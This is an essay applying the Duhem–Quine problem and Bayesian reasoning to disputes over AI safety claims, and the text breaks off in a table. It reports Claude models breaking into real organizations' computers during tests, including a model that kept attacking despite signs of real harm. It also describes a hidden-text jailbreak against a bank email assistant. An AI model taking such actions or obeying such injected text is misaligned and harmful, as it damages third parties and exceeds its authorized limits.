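# Does one observed AI failure refute a safety claim? The Duhem–Quine problem in AI safety

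## Why a failed prediction refutes a bundle of claims

The Duhem–Quine problem in the philosophy of science, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American logician W. V. O. Quine, concerns what a failed prediction refutes. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the test conditions. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or any of these assumptions may be false. The problem comes up in AI safety when someone shows a system doing what its developer had said it would not do, and the developer answers that the example does not count.

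In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the computers of three real organizations during security tests. The test instructions said everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to a failure of test software and operations than to a failure of alignment (the models' disposition to act as their developers intend). Six weeks later, after more experiments, Anthropic revised its explanation of the same break-ins and found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

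### The logic of a counterexample

A safety claim states that an AI system does not do, or only rarely does, some harmful thing under stated conditions. The strongest kind is the universal claim that the system never does it, which passed tests cannot prove. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them. Even without those six, the other 141,000 runs would not have shown that Claude never breaks into real systems, because the next run could have been the first exception. (In August the company found another incident, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.) Proof would require testing every possible input under every condition the claim covers, which nobody can do for a system that accepts free text.

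One true counterexample is enough to contradict a claim that a model never does something. Logicians call this inference modus tollens: if P, then Q; Q is false; therefore P is false. If a model never reveals passwords, it will not reveal one in today's test. It revealed one today, so the claim that it never does is false. The inference is valid whatever P and Q stand for. The reverse inference (if P, then Q; Q is true; therefore P is true) is a fallacy, since Q may be true for some other reason. A model that reveals passwords once in a thousand conversations will also pass most of its tests.

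Refutation therefore looks conclusive, unlike proof, but it depends on the first premise, "if P, then Q". Duhem argued that in any real experiment, P alone does not imply Q.

### Duhem and the speed of light in water

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of the 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, Duhem argued that an experiment cannot work like a proof by contradiction in geometry. A physicist who doubts a proposition deduces from it that a certain phenomenon should occur, sets up the conditions, and sees that it does not occur. But the physicist also relied on a whole group of other theories to make the deduction and read the instruments. The experiment shows that there is at least one error among the proposition and these theories, but not where it is.

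One of Duhem's examples shows how a claim can survive a failed prediction. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener deduced from this that two beams crossing in a particular way should produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his deduction also assumed, among other things, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that if intensity were measured by mean potential energy instead, one could keep Neumann's claim without contradicting Wiener's observations.

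The better-known case concerns the nature of light. Newton's emission theory treated light as a stream of tiny projectiles. Together with assumptions about how a transparent substance attracts and repels those projectiles, it implied that the index of refraction between two substances equals the speed of light in the one it enters divided by its speed in the one it leaves, so light should travel faster in water than in air. The rival wave theory implied the opposite. François Arago proposed a way to compare the two speeds, and Léon Foucault made it workable with a turning mirror. The observer would see two spots, one colorless and one greenish. The greenish spot would appear on the left if light was faster in water and on the right if it was faster in air. In 1850, it appeared on the right. *Historical synthesis supporting Duhem's demonstration of the impossibility of the 'experimentum crucis'*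 (Morizot, 2023) reports that Foucault declared the emission theory incompatible with the facts.

Duhem accepted Foucault's measurement but wrote that it refuted "the system of emission and not the hypothesis of emission". The mistake might lie in the idea that light consists of projectiles or in the assumptions about the forces that water exerts on them. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough to try could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result. The experiment also did not prove that light is a wave in a mechanical medium. Proving that would have required listing every possible theory of light and eliminating all the others. James Clerk Maxwell later proposed a theory that was not on Arago's list, in which light is a periodic electrical disturbance.

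Philosophers and historians still argue about this example. Morizot's historical study supports Duhem. Cassini (2015) defends crucial experiments, which are tests meant to decide between two theories. On this view, such a test can confirm one theory and count against its rivals, even if it does not always give enough reason to accept or reject any of them. The two positions are closer than they look, because Duhem never held that the evidence leaves a physicist helpless. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a problem from the symptoms of the whole body, unlike a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the emission theory for years with one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem said that "good sense" did.

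Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, and he warned that passions and interests cloud it more than anything else. He thought vanity makes physicists too lenient with their own systems and too harsh on other people's. His warning also applies to a company explaining a failure of its own product.

### Quine's extension to all knowledge

Duhem meant the argument for physics. He thought tests in physiology were logically simpler, as when an experimenter cuts a nerve root and watches whether the limb still moves. But he thought the argument also applied to physiologists who use a thermometer or a galvanometer, because trusting the reading means trusting the physics behind the instrument.

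Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, removed the restriction. One of the two dogmas is the belief that each statement, taken by itself, has its own set of experiences that would support it or count against it. Quine proposed instead that statements about the world meet experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". This is holism, the thesis that hypotheses can be tested only in groups. Quine pictured all knowledge, from geography to logic, as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. A conflict at the edge forces a change somewhere in the fabric, but we have a good deal of choice about where. Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere.

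Quine's example of a statement near the edge of our system of beliefs is that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Suppose you believe this, then walk the length of the street and see only wooden houses. You would drop the belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that you could keep it by changing your mind about what brick looks like or which street you are on, or, as a last resort, by deciding that you are hallucinating. Quine did not recommend this. He thought people would drop the belief without hesitation because they prefer to disturb the rest of their beliefs as little as possible. In his view, nothing firmer than this preference and a taste for simplicity separates the statement about houses from a law of physics or logic.

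The common label "Duhem–Quine thesis" thus covers two claims of very different strength, and *Underdetermination in Science*, a book chapter that traces the idea through both writers, calls it an inappropriate name for any single thesis. Quine's version has drawn much heavier criticism, notably from the philosopher Larry Laudan. Disputes about AI failures need only Duhem's version. Someone can doubt a leaked chatbot transcript without revising the laws of logic, by questioning one ordinary statement that linked the safety claim to the observation and that could be false. Such a statement is usually called an auxiliary assumption, and a failure refutes the bundle made up of the safety claim and all its auxiliary assumptions.

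### Neptune and Vulcan

Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction is sometimes correct, though it can sound like cheating. In astronomy, it was right in one case and wrong in another that involved the same theory and one of the same astronomers.

By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an eighth would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846, an observer in Berlin, working from Le Verrier's figures, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

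Mercury's orbit also conflicted with Newton's theory, because its closest point to the sun moved forward slightly more with each revolution than the theory predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist. The discrepancy remained until 1915, when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it. This time the error was in Newton's theory, which astronomers had tried to preserve by adding a planet.

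The two moves are logically identical, and no one could have told the good one from the bad one by looking only at the failed predictions. The difference became clear later, because each new assumption was that a planet existed in a particular region of the sky, and astronomers could look for it there. Making such an assumption to explain a failed prediction is reasonable while the search is on, but becomes less so with every search that finds nothing.

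### The same argument for an AI system

Applying this argument to AI requires a few terms. A model is a computer program that turns an input, usually text, into an output, such as an answer or a command to other software. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user message. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In an evaluation, someone gives a model tasks and records what it does.

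Let S be the claim that system M never does harmful thing H within scope D, the range of inputs, users and kinds of access that the claim covers. Let R be the report that a record shows M giving output y to input x. R contradicts S only when combined with five assumptions.

1. The record is genuine.
2. The input x is in D.
3. The output y is an instance of H.
4. The setup was realistic enough for the behavior to tell us about use.
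5. The thing tested is the M of the claim.

Call them A1 to A5. If S and all five were true, there would be no such record. The inference then runs:

(S ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) → ¬R

R

therefore ¬(S ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A5)

The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "implies". This is modus tollens again, and it is valid, but it shows only that at least one of the six statements is false. Six statements can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the report rules out only the one in which all six are true. Someone who is certain of A1 to A5 can still conclude that S is false, as in the simple refutation. Someone less certain can be no more confident in the refutation than in the least certain of the five, and needs probabilities to say how likely each of the six statements is to be false.

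The fourth assumption, A4, matters because people usually mean a safety claim to be about real use and treat tests as evidence about that use. If S instead says that M never does H anywhere, including in staged tests, then a staged failure contradicts S whether or not A4 is true.

Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' email. The supplier claims that, in ordinary correspondence sent to the bank's service address, the assistant never discloses a customer's account details to another person. An outside tester then publishes a log. In it, a woman who says she is a customer's daughter emails to ask for her father's balance, and the assistant replies with the balance and the last four digits of the account number.

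The supplier might first question whether the log is genuine. It is a text file that anyone could have typed, and the mail server has no record of such a reply. If the log was fabricated, A1 is false, the reported failure didn't happen, and the log is no evidence against S.

Suppose instead that the reply is real, but the daughter's email contains a paragraph of white text on a white background that orders the assistant to ignore its rules. That is a jailbreak, and the supplier says the claim covered only ordinary correspondence. A2 is then false, so the failure does not refute S, but a claim with that exception may be of little use to a bank that receives email from strangers.

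A defender of the claim could also cite the customer's file, which shows that the daughter holds power of attorney for her father and is entitled to know the balance. The assistant did disclose account details to another person in the ordinary sense, but the defender would say that H always meant unauthorized disclosure. A3 then fails and S stands, but H is now narrower than most readers of the original claim would have guessed.

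The fault may instead lie in how the test was staged. The father's name in the log is "Test Customer 1", and every address ends in "example.com". Perhaps the assistant treated the message as a drill in which no real person's money was at stake, and would have refused a real daughter. Someone who denies A4 for this reason accepts everything in the log but denies that it predicts anything about how the assistant would handle the bank's real inbox.

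Finally, the tester may not have tested the bank's assistant. The tester downloaded the same weights and ran them in a homemade scaffold, without the system prompt that forbids disclosure to relatives and without the filter that checks outgoing mail. If M in the claim means the whole installed service, A5 is false and the log comes from a different system.

Each of these replies is a statement about the facts or about what the claim meant, and most can be checked, much as astronomers checked for Neptune. Investigators can settle the first with server records and test the fourth by repeating the exchange with realistic names to see whether the assistant refuses.

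Anthropic's second look at the Claude break-ins included a check of that kind. Here S is the claim that Claude does not attack the systems of real organizations. The July account mainly denied A4, because the instructions had said that there was no internet and the models' written reasoning kept describing real computers as part of the exercise. It also suggested that A5 might be false, since the models had run without the safeguards that protect the released products. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed both the company's operational security and the models. For the September assessment, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, from points partway through its own transcript, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became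 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have inferred so much about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. The explanation based on missing safeguards held up better, because the filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents reported in July. The same records are therefore strong evidence against a claim about the bare model, but much weaker evidence against a claim about the product that customers use.

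## How much freedom holism really gives

Anthropic revised its July explanation of the Claude break-ins after its later experiments had made that explanation a poor one, but it could have kept blaming the test setup without contradicting itself. Duhem's thesis, the weak form of holism, is that logic alone does not determine which member of the bundle is false. Many readers have taken from Quine the much stronger thesis that one may rationally keep any claim, whatever happens. If that were true, a developer who still asserted "our model never does this" after a thousand failures would be as reasonable as a critic who had stopped believing the claim.

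### Laudan's argument against the strong thesis

In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan starts from Quine's remark that we can hold any statement true come what may, and asks whether "can" means that this is possible or that it is rational. People can keep a belief despite overwhelming evidence, but that only shows that they can be stubborn. The remark matters to science only if it means that keeping the belief is rational.

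To show that, Quine would have had to examine the rules scientists use to choose between theories and show that they never favor one theory over another. Laudan finds that Quine examined only one rule, which is to reject any theory with a known counterexample. Scientists also prefer theories that correctly predicted something surprising, and theories that have passed tests on many kinds of phenomena. These preferences might favor one theory over another even if the rule about counterexamples never did.

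Laudan then discusses four ways he finds in Quine of saving a refuted statement. One is to change what its words mean. If "Elm Street" now refers to Oak Street, which has brick houses, then "there are brick houses on Elm Street" comes out true, but this saves only the wording. Two others are to change the laws of logic and to plead hallucination, and Laudan replies that Quine gives no reason to think either would be rational. The remaining way, which he takes more seriously, is to adjust the auxiliary assumptions until the theory and the evidence no longer conflict.

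His main objection to it is that "no longer conflict" can mean two things. It can mean that the theory is merely compatible with the evidence, which one can always achieve by deleting whichever assumption linked the theory to the failed prediction, without replacing it. Or it can mean that the theory, together with some new assumptions, entails what people observed. Nobody has proved that suitable nontrivial assumptions always exist. Quine conceded in a letter to the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum that the Duhem–Quine thesis is "untenable if taken nontrivially".

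Laudan argues that the strong thesis requires any theory to be as well supported by any evidence as each of its known rivals. The theory that the earth is flat would then be as well supported as the theory that it is round. Even entailing the evidence would not be enough to establish this, because every statement entails itself without explaining itself, and a theory built to fit an observation may gain no support from it.

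He also offers a historical case in which this was false. Newton's theory implied that the earth bulges at the equator, while the followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere or one stretched toward the poles. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure the earth's shape, using techniques both sides had accepted beforehand. Most of the scientists who assembled the results sympathized with the Cartesian side, but they too agreed that the earth is wider at the equator. Anyone who also accepted the rule that one should prefer whichever of the two theories predicted correctly had to prefer Newton's. Laudan needs only one case like this, in which evidence and a plausible rule together settled a choice that logic had left open. He does not say that the expeditions proved Newton right or refuted Descartes, and he allows that some unknown third theory might have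 done as well.

Laudan is probably criticizing Quine's readers more than Quine. He doubts that Quine would have accepted the strong thesis if asked directly, and notes that Quine later wrote of a strong presumption in favor of observation reports. Laudan's distinction between compatibility and entailment holds either way, and it is useful for judging excuses.

### An excuse that explains nothing

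Suppose the supplier of the bank's email assistant responds to the log about "Test Customer 1" only by saying that the test was unrealistic. The supplier has then deleted A4. The remaining statements, S ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A5, no longer imply that there will be no such log, so the contradiction is gone. But they give no reason to expect the log either, and the supplier has not explained why the assistant sent the balance.

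Now suppose the supplier replaces A4 with a definite statement, B: the assistant gives out account details if and only if it recognizes the account as fake. B leads us to expect the reply in the log, given the customer's name and the "example.com" addresses. It also implies that the assistant will refuse if the tester repeats the exchange with a believable name and address, and the tester can check this that afternoon.

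Laudan points out that deleting an assumption to save a theory usually also removes some of the theory's support, because the assumption was needed elsewhere. The supplier's own evidence for S probably consists of staged emails to invented customers. If the assistant's handling of staged emails is no guide to how it treats real ones, then the supplier can't count the ten thousand that the assistant handled correctly as evidence for S either. The supplier could answer that only this test was unrealistic, but it would then have to say how this test differed from the others, and so would need something like B after all.

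### Good sense

Duhem would have agreed with much of this. "Pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments," he wrote, in a sentence Laudan uses as his motto. Duhem imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. The first keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections and sources of error, while the second replaces a fundamental hypothesis. Neither can accuse the other of being illogical. But we may reasonably think the second too hasty if a slight correction would have rescued a large and well-built theory, or the first childish for endlessly patching a failing theory when a simple and solid one could replace it. Duhem said that good sense guides these judgments.

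Good sense settles little while a dispute is going on. Duhem admitted that its reasons do not strike everyone at the same time or with the same clarity, so each camp can claim to have good sense on its side. He was confident that one side eventually gives up, but he gave no way of telling when it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the cases of Neptune and Vulcan and concludes that good sense is of little if any help. In a dispute over an AI product, the developer usually has the best access to the records and also has the kind of interest in the outcome that Duhem warned about. Outsiders therefore need rules that they can check a party's conduct against.

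### Popper's rules

The philosopher Karl Popper is best known for the view that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He knew that a determined defender can always protect a theory from refutation, and he listed the main ways to do it: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, altering a definition, questioning the experimenter's reliability or honesty, and questioning whether the theorist derived the prediction correctly. Most of the supplier's possible replies are on this list. Calling the log a forgery questions the experimenter's honesty, and narrowing "disclosure" to "unauthorized disclosure" alters a definition.

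Popper granted that these moves break no law of logic, and that a theory's logical form doesn't show whether its supporters will resort to them. He proposed that scientists resolve not to save their theories this way, and adopt a methodological rule for each kind of move. They may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that it rules out more than before. If they change a definition, they must examine the result as a new system. If they reject an experiment that others can repeat, they must produce a counter-experiment. Popper made an exception for small, harmless assumptions, such as attributing a measurement that nobody can repeat to error.

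One of Popper's own examples shows that his rule about auxiliary hypotheses is hard to apply. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had suggested that objects contract in the direction of their motion, which would explain the null result of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no testable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. Grünbaum later showed that it did have testable consequences, and Popper conceded this. He still held that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity, and said that it might illustrate how hypotheses can be ad hoc to different degrees. An excuse for an AI failure can likewise be more or less ad hoc, so calling it ad hoc doesn't settle whether to accept it.

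Popper's rules also have to cover the reports used to refute a theory, which he called basic statements. A basic statement describes an observable event at a particular place and time, such as the presence of a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. If that statement is true, not all ravens are black. But any basic statement can be doubted, and investigators can always test it further by deducing other basic statements from it. Popper thought they stop testing when they agree that a statement is good enough, and resume if someone objects. He compared them to a jury, which decides a question of fact under rules of procedure. The jurors' verdict isn't true just because they reached it, and a court can overturn it.

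He added that scientists should not reject a theory over a few stray reports. They need an effect that others can reproduce, or at least check. If the ravens die before a skeptic reaches the zoo, the skeptic can still question witnesses and look at documents. This applies fairly well to chatbot logs too. But unlike a defendant, who doesn't sit on the jury, a developer often decides whether to accept a report about its own model.

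### Lakatos and the long run

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos (1968) argued that these rules, taken at face value, would make scientists give up theories too soon. He distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. Suppose the radio observatory at Jodrell Bank uses a theory of radio optics to work out the positions of satellites around a distant radio star, and those positions conflict with our best theory of gravity. Investigators choose which of the two theories to trust as the fixed standard, and the result then refutes the other.

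Lakatos's remedy was to judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a hard core of central claims, which supporters agree not to give up when predictions fail, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change instead. They have some idea in advance of how to change them, as Newtonians knew to look for an unseen body when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit. This persistence is sometimes justified. If the earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers could not detect the shift for almost three centuries after Copernicus, but they were right to keep his theory, because better instruments revealed the shift in 1838.

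Lakatos set a limit on loyalty to a research programme by asking what changes to it achieve. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something the old one did not and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only patch it to fit each new failure.

*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarizes Lakatos as holding that a hypothesis falls when it is superseded by another that has more empirical content and fits the evidence. Physicists had to wait for Einstein before they could replace Newton's mechanics. A bank can't wait centuries, and it doesn't need a better theory of the assistant to stop believing "the assistant never discloses account details". It can simply believe that the assistant sometimes does. Lakatos's hard core is therefore a bad model for how a developer should treat its own safety claim.

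Judging the whole series of revisions does work for safety claims. Suppose the supplier answers one leak by saying that the claim never covered emails with hidden text, the next by excluding emails in languages other than English, and a third by excluding emails from relatives. Each excuse might be acceptable on its own, but each version of the claim rules out less than the one before, so the programme is degenerating. A different supplier might blame hidden text for all three leaks and predict that filtering it out will stop such leaks in every language. If the filter works, that supplier has learned something about the assistant.

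### How to test an excuse

Following Popper and Lakatos, an outsider can check whether an excuse for a failure has independent evidence behind it, whether it leads to a new prediction, and whether it was available before the failure.

Independent evidence is a reason to believe the excuse other than that it would save the claim. The excuse "The assistant must have known it was a drill, or it would never have sent the balance" has no independent evidence, because the only reason given for it is the good behavior in dispute. If the supplier says the log is forged and the mail server has no record of the reply, the missing record is independent evidence, provided someone other than the supplier can inspect the server.

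A new prediction is one that the original claim did not already make, like B's prediction that the assistant will leak details of other obviously fake accounts. The prediction must also turn out to be true. Astronomers made a legitimate prediction that the planet Vulcan existed, and it was false. Until someone has checked the prediction, the excuse is a conjecture, and the supplier shouldn't describe the failure as explained.

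It matters that the statement was available before the failure because nobody could then have tailored it to fit the log. Popper made a similar demand of theories. As Lakatos describes his view, intellectual honesty means "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give one's position up". If the bank's contract already excluded emails with hidden text, the supplier did not invent the exclusion to explain this leak. But the exclusion must also be specific, because a contract that excludes "unusual inputs" would excuse nearly any failure, however early the supplier wrote it.

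An excuse doesn't have to pass all three tests. Astronomers proposed Neptune only after Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and Neptune turned out to exist. Independent evidence and a successful new prediction can make up for offering an excuse only after the failure, since they also guard against choosing it only because it fits. An excuse that passes none of the tests is ad hoc, and the failure should count against the claim almost as much as if nobody had offered the excuse.

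### Must the auxiliary assumptions be true?

So far, we have treated each auxiliary assumption as either true or false, and a false one as enough to protect the safety claim from refutation. The philosopher Corey Dethier, in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, objects that this repeats Duhem's mistake of confusing the assumptions needed to derive a prediction with those needed for the result to be evidence.

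Dethier's *How to do things with theory* takes an example from the same dispute about the earth's shape. Newton and Christiaan Huygens had different theories of gravity, which implied different amounts of flattening and so different strengths of gravity from place to place. Experimenters measured gravity by timing pendulums and using the formula a = 4π²l/T², where a is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the pendulum's length and T is the time of one full swing. The formula is strictly false because it ignores how far the pendulum swings. If it had to serve as a true premise, the experiments could not have supported any theory. But the error is negligible for small swings, and Huygens told his experimenters to keep them small. Dethier concludes that the formula is a tool, like a thermometer, and needs only to be reliable for the task.

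In his other example, the false assumption is indispensable. Biologists sometimes suspect that carrying two different versions of a gene is an advantage, as with sickle-cell anemia. They start from the Hardy–Weinberg model, which predicts how common each combination will be if, among other things, the population is infinite and no combination helps survival. If the versions have frequencies p and q, a fraction 2pq of the next generation should carry both. With frequencies of 90% and 10%, that is 18%, and a lasting surplus over 18% is evidence of an advantage. The model is useful here because it assumes there is no advantage, which is false whenever the biologists' suspicion is correct.

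Both of these are tests that a hypothesis can pass, but the point applies to failures too. Showing that an assumption is not strictly true doesn't discredit a failed test unless the error is big enough to matter. This is important for A4, the assumption that the setup was realistic. No staged test matches real use in every detail, so if A4 required a perfect match, every failure could be excused. A4 requires only that the setup be realistic enough, which is a question about reliability. The "example.com" addresses matter only if they change what the assistant does. The same goes for A5, the assumption that the right thing was under test, since a slightly older version of the assistant may be a very good guide to the current one. Dethier's objection has less force against the other three. A forged log differs in kind from a genuine one with small errors, and whether an email was in scope,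 or a disclosure harmful, depends on the terms of the claim.

Even for A4 and A5, someone has to know how large the error is. Physicists know how a pendulum's error grows with its swing, and a thermometer that always reads 20 degrees too high is still useful to someone who knows this. AI testers often have no such correction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) looks for "felicitous falsehoods", false assumptions that still serve their purpose, in safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One candidate is the assumption that a human's ability to act stealthily in a threat scenario is equivalent to an AI's in deployment. Another assumption divides a model's awareness of its own situation into knowing relevant facts, using them, and seeking out new ones. The paper classes this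 assumption as unvalidated because the safety case gives no evidence that these three components cover everything. The assumption may still be useful, but nobody has measured how large its error is.

### Is the problem easier for AI than for physics?

Finding the faulty assumption is in some ways much easier with an AI system than in physics. Duhem thought that a physicist's experiment puts a whole body of theory at risk. The bank and its supplier have only five assumptions to argue about, none of them a law of nature, and they can test most of the factual ones separately. An AI system is more like the watch in Duhem's comparison than the doctor's patient. Engineers can copy it, give the copy the same email a hundred times, then remove the system prompt or the outgoing filter and try again. Astronomers could not rerun the orbit of Uranus without Neptune. Dethier argues that how well testers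 can separate the parts of a test depends on whether they can check each tool in another setting or replace it with a different one, and AI testers can often do both.

Assumptions that have been listed still need to be justified. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies assumptions behind AI evaluations, including that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The paper concludes that many of these "cannot currently be well justified", and proposes that regulators require a halt to development when the justification is inadequate. This problem is most serious for passed tests, because a tester who has seen the assistant leak a balance doesn't need to have thought of every other way it could leak one, or to have drawn out everything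 it can do. Whether the test was a valid stand-in for real use also matters after a failure, and the obvious check, a more realistic test, depends on the same kind of assumption. The supplier and the tester may have to accept Popper's answer, which is to stop checking when both are satisfied.

The meanings of the words in a claim pose a harder problem, and Duhem discussed a similar one with the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy had argued that no experiment could contradict this law, because it defines "freely". If a body's acceleration varies, we say that something obstructed it. Duhem replied that "free fall" also has an ordinary meaning. When a body falls freely in the ordinary sense but its acceleration varies, physicists can either give up the theory or look for an obstacle such as air resistance. They look for the obstacle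 because doing so has worked many times and the theory explains a great deal, but no definition guarantees that this will always be the right choice.

"Harmful" and "in scope" can turn into definitions in the way Le Roy described. If the supplier counts an email as ordinary correspondence only when the assistant handles it properly, no logged email could ever refute the claim. A physicist who blames the air can measure its resistance, but no instrument measures whether an email was ordinary. The supplier also wrote the claim and will naturally be the one to explain what it meant, whereas no single physicist decides what "free fall" means.

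Some clarifications after the event are fair. If the daughter holds power of attorney, most people would not call the disclosure harmful, even if the claim, read literally, forbids it. Popper's demand that a claim be re-examined when its definitions change helps to separate such a clarification from a dodge. The supplier has to apply the new wording to the old results as well, because using the narrow meaning of "harmful" for the failure and the broad one for the passes changes the claim to suit the results. If telling an authorized relative is harmless, earlier tests in which the assistant turned away authorized relatives are no longer evidence that it protects customers, and some may be evidence that it is bad at its job.

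Factual disputes about AI are thus easier to settle than Duhem's, at least for people with access to the system and its records, but disputes about what the claim covered are harder. If the supplier never said what "ordinary correspondence" meant, investigators could establish every fact about the daughter's email and still not know whether the claim was false.

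## Dividing the blame by probability

The bank and its supplier may agree on what the safety claim covers and still be unsure whether the tester made a mistake. They know from logic alone only that the claim and the assumptions about the test can't all be true. They can use probabilities to work out how much to lower their confidence in the claim and in each assumption. The philosopher of science Dorling (1982) used such calculations in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* to argue that scientists who seemed stubborn after a failed prediction were often reasoning correctly.

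His approach is Bayesian, meaning it treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them using Bayes's theorem. A person's prior for a statement is the probability they give it before considering new evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards.

### Updating on a refutation

Let h be the claim under test, a an auxiliary assumption and e the observed failure. P(e|h) is the probability of e if h is true. The odds of h are the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9. In terms of odds, Bayes's theorem is

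new odds of h = old odds of h × P(e|h) / P(e|¬h)

The failure therefore counts against h to the extent that it was more likely to happen if h is false. But h implies nothing about e without a, so we have to consider both the case where a is true and the case where it is false. If h and a are independent, meaning that learning about one would tell us nothing about the other, then

P(e|h) = P(e|h ∧ a) P(a) + P(e|h ∧ ¬a) P(¬a)

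P(e|¬h) = P(e|¬h ∧ a) P(a) + P(e|¬h ∧ ¬a) P(¬a)

Because e contradicts h and a together, P(e|h ∧ a) is zero, and the first term of the first equation disappears. Three combinations remain possible: h is true and a is false, h is false and a is true, or both are false. The posterior depends on each combination's prior probability and on how probable the failure is under it.

### The moon's acceleration

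Dorling's main example comes from astronomy. Observations showed that the moon was very gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this, and astronomers celebrated it as a triumph for Newton. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction conflicted with the observations. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was changing the earth's rotation enough to matter. If the earth turns more slowly, the days get longer and the moon appears to speed up.

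This looks like a double standard. To test this, Dorling estimated what a typical astronomer of the time would have believed before knowing how theory and observation compared. He set the prior of the relevant part of Newton's theory at 0.9 and that of the assumption about the earth's rotation at 0.6.

If the assumption was false, an unknown influence on the earth could have produced the discrepancy whether or not Newton was right. Dorling put the probability of a discrepancy of about the observed size at 1/20 in either case. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, a rival theory of gravity had to account for the moon's acceleration, and Dorling estimated that only about 2 percent of the rivals would do so even roughly. That makes the probability 1/50 of 1/20, or 1/1000. The two equations become

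P(e|h) = 0 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

P(e|¬h) = 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0206

The odds of Newton's theory fall from 9 to 9 × 0.02/0.0206, or about 8.74, so its probability falls only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.897. The same method lowers the probability of the assumption from 0.6 to about 0.003.

The result is lopsided because of the 2 percent. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory also implied no long-term acceleration, so the observed acceleration counted equally against them. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel did imply an acceleration, but usually one that was far too large. The 2 percent is a share of the astronomer's belief in all the rivals, including unknown ones, and Dorling thought it was generous. The 1/20 makes no difference because it appears in every term and cancels out.

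The priors matter much less than one might expect. Dorling reversed them, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the initially more probable assumption fell to 0.067. He concluded that it is "quite wrong" to suppose that the most probable member of a refuted group generally loses the least probability. The priors can matter less than how well the alternatives to each member predict the evidence.

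### Why a safety claim has less protection

The main rival to a safety claim does predict the failure. Let h be the claim that the bank's assistant, as installed, never discloses account details to another person. If h is false, the assistant has some disposition to disclose them, and we would expect to see a log of it doing so sooner or later. Let a be the assumption that the tester ran the whole service, including the system prompt that forbids disclosure. If a is false, the tester ran a stripped-down copy that may disclose details even if the full service never does.

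Suppose the priors of h and a are again 0.9 and 0.6, h and a are independent, and the leak is equally likely under each of the three surviving combinations. Then P(e|h) is 0.4 times P(e|¬h), so the odds of the safety claim fall from 9 to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and its probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.78. The probability of the assumption falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. The table compares this case with the moon case and sets the highest likelihood of the failure to 1.

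| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of e, moon | Posterior, moon | Likelihood of e, assistant | Posterior, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h true, a true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
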